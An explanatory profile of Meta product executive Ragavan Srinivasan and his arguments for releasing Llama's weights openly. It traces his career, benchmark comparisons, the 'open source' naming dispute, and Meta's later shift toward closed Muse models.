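# Ragavan Srinivasan on Meta's open-weight Llama releases

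## Who Srinivasan is and what he wrote before Llama

Ragavan Srinivasan is a technology executive who in November 2023 became a vice president of product at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He led the team that planned and released Llama, Meta's family of large language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment). Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own machines, while OpenAI and Google mostly sold access to their models as an online service.

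His main public statement on the subject is The TED AI Show's interview of 15 October 2024, *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI*. In it he said he was responsible for Llama's roadmap, the plan of what each version should be able to do. He said the team weighed three goals in drawing it up: making progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), providing features that Meta's own products needed, and meeting the needs of outside developers, which his team had to find out and rank against the rest. He described AGI as systems with superhuman abilities that help people stay connected. The team weighed these goals to decide, for example, whether Llama should understand images before video. Because he was responsible for such choices, his views on openness and safety count for more than a spokesman's would.

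### Weights, APIs and the Llama releases

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with a second, fixed set of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. Srinivasan described the weights as how the model makes decisions, "for lack of a better way to describe it".

The number of weights, also called parameters, is the usual measure of a model's size. At two bytes each, a billion weights take up 2 gigabytes, which a phone can hold, and eight billion take up 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes and require data-centre hardware.

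Most of the cost of a model comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns general knowledge from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to suit the model to a task. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Anyone with the weights can run the model offline, fine-tune it and copy it. The usual alternative is an API, which lets developers send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The API provider receives every request, can refuse it, and can change or withdraw the model. A company that publishes weights can't do any of this with the copies people already have.

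Srinivasan usually calls Llama "open source", a stronger term than "open-weight". As Fortune (2024) pointed out that December, Llama does not meet the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which traditionally decides which software licences qualify. When his interviewer raised this, he replied that the community had yet to work out what the term should mean for models.

These are the main releases, with sizes in billions of parameters:

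| Release | Date | Sizes | Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Before he joined |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Before he joined |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | After |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | After |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | After |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 | After |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 | After |

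Srinivasan was working elsewhere during the events in the first two rows. Meta offered the original Llama only to researchers, and the weights soon leaked. It then released Llama 2 for general use, after an internal argument that Fortune (2024) described in a November article. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, the head of its research lab, wanted a wide release. Opponents worried, among other things, that customers would get used to a free product. Srinivasan told his interviewer that he "wasn't here when some of these decisions happened" and had learned about them from colleagues. His account of why Meta opened Llama 2 is therefore second-hand, but he has first-hand knowledge from Llama 3 onward.

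### Career

The fullest account of his working life is The Org's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts. According to the profile, he finished a master's degree in computer science at Virginia Tech in 2000, then worked at Hewlett-Packard and the software company VMware, mainly on open-source initiatives. He also co-founded Kids on Computers, which set up computer labs in developing countries.

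In October 2006 the education writer Steve Hargadon posted an interview with a Ragavan Srinivasan of Hewlett-Packard, who gave a primer on open-source licences. It appears to be an independent record of Srinivasan's years at the company. That this is the same man is an inference, but the employer, the subject and the interest in school computing all fit. Hargadon (2006), in *Two Interviews on Free and Open Source Software in Education*, paired the interview with one of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. According to P2P Foundation's *Ragavan Srinivasan on Open Licenses in Education*, a high point was his distinction between using free software in schools for ordinary computing and using it to teach programming. Using it to teach programming depends on being able to open the program up and change it, which is close to what he would later say about model weights.

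He was a director of product at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, from June 2009 to August 2012. The Org lists him at Facebook for the next nine years as "Partner and Head of Product for Facebook AI", which seems to combine two jobs. Zonebourse's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, a market-data profile, lists him as head of product at Meta from 2012 to 2021 and then as a partner at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, from 2022 to 2023. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an undated investor page, lists a "Ragavan S", apparently him, as head of product at Facebook AI, so that part of the title is probably right. But he is unlikely to have held it for all nine years, because Facebook only set up its AI research lab in December 2013.

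According to The Org, Srinivasan worked at General Catalyst from January 2022 to September 2023 and returned to Meta that November. Sources also credit other people with leading work on Llama. Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* introduces Spisak, another Meta product head, as the leader of the team behind that model, and Postman's *Rangaprabhu Parthasarathy* credits a director of product with leading work on the development and launch of Llama models. A vice president would normally rank above a director, but The Org does not place Srinivasan in Meta's organizational chart, and it is unclear who reported to whom.

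Srinivasan's current role is also unclear. The Org still listed him as a vice president at Meta in August 2025. Zonebourse shows no current post, but it also omits his return to Meta, so it is weak evidence that he has left. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported a May 2025 memo that put Llama in a unit under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. In August, Fortune (2025) described another reorganisation under the new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, with some executives expected to leave. No known source establishes whether Srinivasan kept charge of the roadmap through these changes, or whether he is still at Meta in December 2026.

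### The Mozilla app marketplace

Srinivasan posted at Mozilla under the name "ragavan". The attribution is secure because Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript and Mozilla's chief technology officer at the time, credited one of the posts to Ragavan Srinivasan by full name in *Mobile Web API Evolution*, citing it as his inspiration. Several posts on the Mozilla author page are about Firefox Home, a free app that brought a user's Firefox history, bookmarks and open tabs to the iPhone. Mozilla distributed the app through Apple's App Store, and Srinivasan's next project was meant to offer an alternative to stores of that kind.

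That project was a marketplace for apps built with HTML5, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. Srinivasan described the problem behind it in a December 2011 post (ragavan (2011), in *Mozilla Labs Apps Developer Preview and documentation are here!*). Apps were "tied to closed ecosystems", he wrote. They did not work across all devices, other apps and web services could not access their data, and users had too little choice. He named no company, but commenters quickly named Apple and Google.

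Developers would write an app once, and it would run on any modern device, operating system or browser. They could sell it through Mozilla's shop, and Mozilla hoped that various other shops would open alongside it. Users would no longer depend on one maker's devices for their apps. With the December post, Mozilla opened a trial of the submission and sales process to 3,000 developers. In a second post, in February 2012, it announced that general submissions would open the following week, ahead of a public launch later that year. In that post, Mozilla (2012), Srinivasan called the marketplace the first of its kind to be independent of both device and operating system.

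Both posts are launch announcements, and they assert that the open web is better more than they argue for it. Readers raised objections. One asked why Mozilla had invented a new app format when the web's standards body and Google's Chrome browser each already had one. Robert Nyman, a Mozilla colleague, answered that none of the existing formats quite suited Mozilla's aims. Another reader pointed out that closed stores check apps for malware, and that this might be the main reason people used them. Nyman replied that Mozilla's store would take the normal precautions. He added that in the long run companies could also offer apps from their own sites, and users would have to judge whom to trust. A third reader complained that Mozilla often took up projects and then abandoned them.

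### The General Catalyst manifesto

Srinivasan's next traceable publication came eleven years later, when General Catalyst published *A Manifesto for Responsible AI* on 10 April 2023. The firm's round-up, *GC on AI*, credits it to Chris Kauffman, Srinivasan, Carin Watson and Alex Momeni. Nothing shows who wrote which part, so Srinivasan lent his name to its positions but may not have drafted them.

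General Catalyst's first recommendation was to spread responsibility. Technologists, who build the models, "must set guardrails for responsible access and use". Practitioners, who build products on top of the models, know their users better and should strengthen those guardrails and add their own. Consumers should moderate themselves and each other, policymakers should protect safety and civil liberties without stifling innovation, and investors should use their money and votes to press for good conduct. General Catalyst used the example of a deepfake, a fabricated video or voice clone of a real person, to ask whether each group should have acted differently. It asked, for instance, whether the technologists should have dropped the research and whether the consumers should have checked before reposting, but left the questions open. The exercise does little to assign blame, but it makes clear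 that the firm did not want the model's maker to carry the whole burden.

The second recommendation was to start early. The firm told founders to "move fast and not break things", and said that for every AI investment memo it wrote, it asked who the company might affect and what might go wrong as it grew. Third, General Catalyst argued that rules only work if a small start-up can comply with them as readily as Google can, so companies need accessible and open tools for testing fairness, explaining decisions, protecting data and screening content. One of the screening tools it recommended came from Hive, a company in its own portfolio.

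The manifesto does not address whether developers should release model weights, so it is not early evidence that Srinivasan favoured open weights. It supports openness in the tools around a model. Its opening line mentions Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, but only as an example of AI reaching consumers. General Catalyst published the manifesto about a month after the first Llama leaked, but it does not mention the leak.

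### What came back in 2024

Srinivasan repeated the Mozilla argument almost unchanged when he was asked on The TED AI Show why Meta built its own models. He said that technologies tend to start out closed and proprietary until an open alternative becomes the default, and gave web browsers as an example. He also said that hobbyists who build on Llama need to know it will be around for a while, which the sceptical reader of 2011 had doubted about Mozilla.

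In 2011 Srinivasan was concerned that data stayed locked inside apps, but by 2024 he was recommending small Llama models because a user's private messages need never leave the phone. His emphasis had shifted from moving data to keeping it in place, though both positions favour the user's control.

Mozilla's commitment to shared standards has no equivalent in Llama. In a February 2012 post, Eich committed Mozilla to proposing standards alongside companies such as Google and Microsoft, and to following whatever the group agreed. Meta alone makes Llama and writes its licence. When Srinivasan spoke of an "open API" in 2024, he meant the Llama Stack, a set of interfaces Meta had defined for building on Llama.

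He kept the manifesto's early start on safety work and its division of labour. He said that safety work on Llama 4 began at the planning stage, and that developers should choose safeguards to suit their own users, with the help of filters Meta supplies. He said nothing comparable about the technologist's duty to set guardrails on *access*, and did not address the fact that this duty is hard to reconcile with a free download. He also left out the manifesto's demands on consumers and investors.

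### How far to trust the record

There are few public sources for Srinivasan's views. The main ones are the 50-minute interview, the Mozilla posts, the 2006 recording and the manifesto. The Mozilla posts are the most reliable evidence of his wording because he published them himself. The career profiles are the least reliable source because they are unsigned and conflict with each other. Only his jobs at Mozilla, General Catalyst and Meta are supported by evidence from him or the employer.

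The interview is good evidence of what Srinivasan argued but weaker evidence of his exact words, because quotations from it follow a machine transcript by the podcast app Metacast, not TED's own. Metacast warns of inaccuracies, and the transcript has many, including "Rogovan Sreenivasan" for his name, "Lama" for the model and, at one point, "AJA" for AGI. Any single quoted word could be wrong, but the transcript is reliable for points he made several times, such as that no other company was releasing models on Meta's scale. He was also speaking as an officer of the company and mostly said "we", and the host called the company's openness "refreshing".

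Other Meta executives spoke about the same topics, and their remarks are easy to misattribute to Srinivasan. Fortune reported from a conference in December 2024 that Manohar Paluri, a vice president of engineering, called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world with "an API for intelligence", which is blunter than any known statement by Srinivasan.

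## His case for releasing the weights

Srinivasan's earliest known statement about Llama dates from 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models. He told Fortune that a much larger one, still in training, was "trending to be on par with some of the best-in-class proprietary models" then on the market. Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples of such proprietary models.

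Fortune corrected the story the same day. It had first reported that Meta would definitely release the large model openly, but Meta had said only that it would decide whether and how to release it after safety testing. In the story, Srinivasan predicted how capable the model would be but did not promise to publish its weights.

Meta published the weights on 23 July as Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecast held up. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), compares the 405B with its rivals on sixteen tests of general knowledge, coding, mathematics and other skills. The 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on fourteen of them. It also beat two models released after Srinivasan spoke: GPT-4o, from May, on nine of the sixteen, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, on eight of the fifteen that have scores for both. Human raters judged its answers about as good as GPT-4's, but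 worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in coding and reasoning.

Meta chose those tests, so an outside check is useful. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *Llama 3.1-405B* page lists a score of 128 for the model, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model ranked second of the 67 in the index at its release, and no model on sale in April scored higher.

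That November, TIME reported seemingly less flattering results from Epoch AI, which had found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year and that the 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Both results can be true, because a model could arrive more than a year late and still be nearly level if the best closed models had improved little in that time. They had gained only about four points on the same index in those 16 months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 126 for the first GPT-4, which has a wide margin of error.

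Srinivasan also said the model would have additional capabilities "baked into it". The 405B could handle several languages, long documents and software tools. But it worked only with text, although Meta had said in April that it wanted its most capable Llama 3 models to take in images and video as well.

### Why Meta builds Llama and gives it away

Srinivasan explained his reasons six months later on The TED AI Show. He put progress towards AGI first among the three goals that shaped Llama's roadmap. When the interviewer suggested that research and products might conflict, Srinivasan disagreed and said that shipping a product was evidence that the research was producing something valuable.

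Srinivasan said the industry had no set definition of AGI. Meta's own definition included superhuman abilities and human connection, and he added a vision of people and AI agents working together towards entertainment, social usefulness and economic prosperity. Unlike most definitions, which describe the range of things a system can do, his is largely about what the system is for, and the purposes he gave are close to Meta's existing business. He gave no test for deciding when Meta had reached AGI.

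None of this explains why Llama should be free. Meta could pursue AGI and improve its own products without releasing the weights, and the goal of serving outside developers assumes that they already have the weights. Srinivasan gave his argument for releasing them when the interviewer asked why Meta did not rely on another company's models, as Apple was doing with OpenAI's.

He gave two reasons. One was that a company with as many users as Meta needs to decide for itself which languages and dialects its model understands, which abilities come first and how fast they arrive. This is a reason for Meta to build its own model, but it would apply equally to a closed one.

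His other reason, which he based on the example of web browsers, was that open ecosystems eventually displace closed ones. Since Meta believed this and had a chance to start an open ecosystem, he argued, it should invest in Llama and release it.

Zuckerberg had made a similar case in July in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. His example was Linux, which began as a cheap, modifiable alternative to companies' closed versions of Unix and became the standard for cloud computing. He was blunter than Srinivasan about control, complaining that Apple taxed developers and blocked Meta's products from its platforms. He also said, as Srinivasan did not in the interview, that Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so it loses little revenue by giving them away. That is a better explanation than the history of browsers for why Meta released its best model while OpenAI did not.

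Srinivasan, describing the first two Llama releases second-hand, said that Meta had shared the first with researchers, as was its tradition, and then opened Llama 2 because of unexpected demand from other developers. For *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, Goldman (2024) spoke to people who were there. LeCun confirmed that the demand had surprised Meta's leaders, but tradition was not the only reason Meta restricted the first release. Meta had shut down the demo of an earlier model, Galactica, after three days of criticism, and LeCun said that this had made the company cautious. Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that posted the leaked Llama weights. Zuckerberg then settled the internal argument over Llama 2 himself. Srinivasan mentioned none of this, although the interviewer had asked him about the leak and the debate.

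### What Meta gets back

The interviewer estimated that Meta had spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing for Llama, and asked how the company measured its return. Srinivasan gave no figure. He said the release "isn't only altruistic", because outsiders make Llama run more efficiently on many kinds of hardware and build tools Meta can use. If Meta needs to connect Llama to "some obscure database", someone else has probably already written the connection.

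Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives evidence for the hardware part. It reports that the chip company Groq had tuned the 405B for fast responses in the cloud, and that Dell had done similar work for companies' own servers. vLLM, a Berkeley laboratory's project for running models efficiently, supported the 405B from the first day. But Meta did not say how much this work was worth to it. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs. This suggests that the general approach can save money, but it is weak evidence about language models.

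All of Srinivasan's examples are software built around the model. He did not claim that outsiders improve the weights Meta trains. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, went further in Goldman's November article, crediting the thousands of developers building on Llama with helping Meta catch up with its rivals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supports Srinivasan's narrower claim. It attributes the gains over earlier versions mainly to better and more varied data and a larger training run, both of which Meta paid for.

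Others doubted that such contributions could justify the expense. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, which hosts Llama, thought Zuckerberg was giving the technology away to keep one or two companies from controlling access to AI. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* suggested a related, unstated motive, which was to hold back competitors such as OpenAI by giving away what they sell.

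Srinivasan came closest to making a case for releasing the weights when he talked about prices. He said Llama had forced down the cost of inference, or running a trained model, because sellers have to cut their prices when a good model is available for free. He presented this as an effect of Llama and did not say it was the aim.

The mechanism is plausible because anyone with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model as a service. Its price therefore tends towards the cost of running it, and companies selling closed models have to offer better ones to charge more. Zuckerberg claimed that developers could run the 405B themselves for about half the cost of using GPT-4o. In October 2026 the industry analyst Nick Patience still saw the same pressure, and argued in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price (Patience, 2026).

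It is harder to say how much of the fall in prices is due to Llama. Platformer observed in 2024 that the leading closed models were also becoming hard to tell apart, which would push prices down even without open models. More recent figures are also ambiguous. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens (fragments of text), and the average price per token fell by 23.2%. But an average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts a price.

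### Other open-weight developers in October 2024

Srinivasan told his interviewer that Meta was "the only organization that pre-trains and open sources". Taken literally, this was wrong:

- Mistral, a French company that former Meta researchers co-founded, had been releasing open models since 2023.
- Google had released its Gemma models in February 2024.
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters, had come out the month before the interview.
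- DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had released a model with 236 billion parameters in May.
- Nvidia's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion, appears in Meta's own comparison with the 405B.

He clearly knew about some of these. When the interviewer brought up Gemma, he replied that a company either commits fully to open source or doesn't, and dismissed "token" offerings. He later narrowed his claim, saying that nobody else was open-sourcing "at our scale".

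That version is much easier to defend. The 405B was larger than any of the models above, and it beat Nemotron 4 on every test for which Meta's comparison has scores for both, including 73.8 against 41.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems. But the claim was about size and quality at one moment, and Srinivasan used it to support a longer-term claim, that a government wanting an open model had only one committed supplier to talk to. Within a few months DeepSeek had made that second claim hard to maintain. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

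### The dispute over the words "open source"

Since Llama 2, Meta's licence has restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a limit Goldman described as aimed mainly at Meta's big competitors. Until July 2024 the licence also barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve other models. Meta has not published the training data.

The Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 700-million limit. In October 2024 the organisation accused Meta of "polluting" the term "open source" and pointed out that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights". Later that month, about two weeks after the interview came out, it published a separate definition for AI, which also requires detailed information about the training data. Hays (2024), in *The debate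 over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*, noted that Llama does not meet that definition either.

Srinivasan replied that the term "open source" came from software, while a model is a combination of software, data and weights. He said people had tried to apply open source to writing, pictures and music, found that it didn't quite fit, and come up with Creative Commons, a set of licences that set out how others may use a work and how to credit it. He expected the community to do the same for models, and said Meta would be closely involved in the discussion. For the time being, he pointed to the downloadable weights and Meta's published interfaces.

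He was right that models differ from programs. A developer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning the weights without seeing the training data, whereas changing a program usually requires its source code. But the comparison with Creative Commons weakens the case for Meta's choice of words. Creative Commons gave its licences a new name, which showed people that the terms were different. By October 2024 models also had a new name, "open weights", which the interviewer had used in his question.

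Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was less conciliatory. He told Goldman that the critics reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music, and said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the definition. Later evidence partly supports him. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so meeting the standard is possible but rare.

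The dispute has practical consequences for Srinivasan's larger argument. If the maker of an open-source browser stops developing it, others can continue from the complete source code. If Meta stopped developing Llama, others could continue from the last set of weights, but they couldn't rebuild the model without the training data. The licence also restricts some of the companies that could best afford to take over.

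### Browsers, training costs and the position in 2026

Browsers are a fair example of an open technology catching up, but a less clear one than Srinivasan suggested. The most widely used browser, Google's Chrome, is a proprietary product built on open-source code that Google largely controls. RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, agrees that closed software came first in operating systems and mobile, and that open alternatives then tried to catch up. But in web servers, programming languages and containers (a way of packaging software), open source usually led and closed products had to catch up. RedMonk groups AI models with operating systems, but adds that the field began with open research and closed later. Srinivasan's sequence is therefore one common pattern, and it doesn't show that the open side must win.

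Cost is the larger difference. A volunteer can fix a fault in a browser on a home computer and send in the change, but nobody can pre-train a leading language model that way. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the 405B. Srinivasan said that very few organisations could afford pre-training, and gave this as a reason to value what Meta was doing. But this also means that the open ecosystem he described as "by the community for the community" depends on a few rich companies continuing to give models away, which Meta no longer does with its most capable model.

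Other companies have since filled the gap, using much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 15% as many calculations to train as the 405B, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 11%. Both score some 20 points higher than the 405B on Epoch's index. The estimates leave out experiments and failed runs, but they show that an open developer can now do much better than Meta's 2024 model without matching the computing used to train it.

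Several studies have measured how long open-weight models take to reach the scores of the best closed ones. They include the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Raschka's comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in TIME | November 2024 | General capability | About a year |
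| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

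The rows use different methods, so they don't form a single trend. Open models lag further on the private benchmarks, where developers can't train on the questions because they have never seen them. This suggests that public tests make open models look somewhat better than they are. Even so, open models trail by months rather than years on every measure.

Whether open-weight models are becoming the default depends on whose use one counts. They handled most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. Yet the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers at roughly 88% of API use by American enterprises, and Fortune (2026) described the American market as increasingly dominated by closed companies. Vercel's customers are developers who have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more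 about price than most. The 88% figure is biased against open models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines may not appear in API figures. It also comes from an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models and has an interest in warning about concentration. Neither figure shows that open-weight models are already the default.

Llama's position has changed more than that of open models in general. In late 2024 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open-source models in use were based on Llama. Zuckerberg expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. By December 2026 the leading open-weight model, according to Raschka, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Srinivasan's prediction about open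 ecosystems could come true without Llama, but much of his business case depends on it. Meta hoped to bring outside developers' improvements in-house, but developers improve the models they use, and those improvements are worth less to Meta if the models belong to someone else.

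## What he told developers and what Meta then did

On The TED AI Show, Srinivasan described six things developers could do with the weights. His case for open weights is weaker for several of them, because a hosted API can support those too.

### Six uses for the weights

One use was private work on a phone or laptop. Srinivasan said that phones sometimes lose their connection, and that people may not want private data to leave the device even if an API provider promises not to look at it. One developer had connected Llama 3 to the iMessages on a laptop and was asking it questions about them. Others were running the 3-billion-parameter model entirely inside a web browser.

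Whether a model fits on a device depends mainly on memory. The weights take up their number multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes:

- 3 billion weights at 4 bits take up 3 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 gigabytes, which many phones can spare.
- 405 billion weights at 16 bits take up 405 × 16 ÷ 8 = 810 gigabytes.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it more coarsely. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the model may lose some accuracy, though the loss can be small. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta used 4-bit weights and other methods to cut a 30-billion-parameter model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, and found "minimal to no degradation" on tasks where the model acts as an agent. But even at 4 bits, the 405B would need about 200 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop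 has.

Srinivasan stressed companies' control over their source code, which is often among their most valuable property. A company can run Llama on its own machines under its own security rules, which matters most in regulated industries. To use an outside API for coding, it has to send its code to the provider. Meta's *Explore all the LlamaCon action on-demand*, a list of conference sessions, advertises the example of Leidos, an American defence contractor that used Llama with the coding tool Sourcegraph. It credits the combination with a 20% gain in efficiency and 33% faster work on new features, but doesn't explain how either was measured.

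He also suggested using Llama to answer employees' questions from internal documents, as Meta did with an assistant called Metamate. He described such a chatbot as "trained on just your enterprise's knowledge", which is misleading because the technique he named, retrieval-augmented generation, doesn't change the model's weights. Software searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, which also works with a hosted API if the company is willing to send it the passages.

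Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Srinivasan gave the example of a drug company fine-tuning a model on private research data, which a general model would handle only superficially. He said this required access to the weights, but a provider can also fine-tune a model for a customer on the provider's own servers. The customer then has to share its data and may not be able to take the finished model elsewhere. Meta itself began to offer this kind of fine-tuning six months later.

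Srinivasan suggested that developers could use the 405B to teach a small model specialised for one company, a technique called distillation. A developer can do this through an API by collecting a large model's answers. Having the weights helps, because the developer can also see the probability that the large model gives to every possible next fragment of text. But the main obstacle with closed models is permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta had dropped its own ban on distillation in July 2024, so the licence did as much as the weights to make this use possible.

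Finally, he said developers could send easy requests, such as a question about the weather, to a small, fast model and save the largest one for hard questions. API customers can do the same by choosing a model for each request. Access to the weights only adds the option of using a small model the developer has made.

Developers need the weights to run a model offline or entirely on their own machines. The other uses are also possible through an outside API, but the weights give developers more privacy and control.

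### The promise that Llama would stay open

Srinivasan thought hobbyists needed "an enduring commitment" rather than a token release, because building on Llama is worthwhile only if new models keep coming. He said a company that fully commits to open source lets that decision shape its data, infrastructure and releases. He also said Llama was "going to stay open" and described this as part of Meta's long-term strategy.

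Srinivasan attached no conditions to this promise, though Meta had been more cautious about the 405B six months earlier. But he was speaking only about Llama, so Meta could build a different, closed family of models without technically breaking the promise. Few listeners would have noticed this limit in 2024, when Meta was building its assistant and its plans for AGI on Llama.

### Connect 2024 and LlamaCon

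Srinivasan's known comments on Meta's annual Connect conference in September 2024 come from the same interview. He was excited that the Meta AI assistant could now speak and understand images. He also said that two weeks earlier, his "North Star" would have been for his children and his mother to talk in languages that each understood, and that Meta now had this. He is not known to have spoken at the conference itself.

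Meta held LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers, on 29 April 2025. Known speakers include Manohar Paluri, the researcher Angela Fan and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. Srinivasan is not on Meta's session list, but the list gives speakers only for the two fireside chats, so he may still have attended. No remarks by him at the event are known, and the announcements made there are evidence only of Meta's position.

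The main announcement at LlamaCon was the Llama API. According to Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), the company would run Llama for developers on its own servers, at first as a limited free preview. Developers could reuse code written for OpenAI's service, and selected customers could fine-tune a small model, Llama 3.3 8B. Meta said it would not train its models on customers' prompts or the responses, and promised that custom models were "yours to take with you wherever you want to host them".

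That promise removed one of the main drawbacks of fine-tuning through an API. Meta could make it because it was already giving Llama models away. The maker of a closed model would find it much harder, since a customised copy contains most of the original. Meta's *Llama API overview* pointed customers to alternatives, including other cloud companies and the customers' own hardware.

Meta also announced that Llama had passed one billion downloads in a little over two years, without explaining how it counted them. One developer may download the same model many times, and an automated system may download it whenever it starts a new server, while a single copy in a data centre can serve millions of people who never download anything. The figure is good evidence of wide interest, but it can't be converted into a number of developers or working products. It is also a running total, so it would keep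 rising even if developers were leaving.

### Llama 4 and Meta's change of course

Some developers did soon move on. Meta had released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, earlier that April. LLMBase's *Meta Muse Spark Model Launches as Closed-Source AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Wired, calls their reception lukewarm. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and on independent rankings. Both accounts date from a year later, when Meta was launching a replacement, so hindsight may have influenced them.

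One hosting company's actions support them. Baseten announced in *Model API Deprecation (Kimi K2 0711, Scout, Maverick)* that it had stopped serving both Llama 4 models on 8 October, apparently in 2025, which would be only six months after their release. It said it drops models when stronger ones are available, and recommended a newer version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Meanwhile, *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta* had announced a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, made up of the company's foundation-model, product and research teams and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. This suggests that the existing Llama team would no longer lead that work.

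In July 2025 Zuckerberg changed Meta's position on openness. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his letter from the previous year, which called open source necessary for a positive AI future. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* noted that he still planned to release some of Meta's work.

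He had also argued that open AI would be safer because governments and institutions with more computing power could restrain bad actors. The new statement implies that this may not hold for more capable models, though he didn't say how capable. Meta would now decide model by model whether to release the weights, so developers no longer had the full commitment Srinivasan had described.

### Which Muse weights are public

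Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include open models, and Meta released the first open one in August.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | No known release |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public |
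| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 2026 | Apparently public since October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |

Muse Glimmer is the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta shrank to under 20 gigabytes. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Unlike the Llama licence, Apache 2.0 has no limit on very large companies. SiliconANGLE reported that in Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer beat Google and Alibaba models of similar size on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

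But Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, whose weights it withheld. In 2024 Srinivasan had offered developers the large model so that they could train small ones from it. For two months in 2026, Meta offered them only a small model, which is close to what he had criticised in Google's Gemma.

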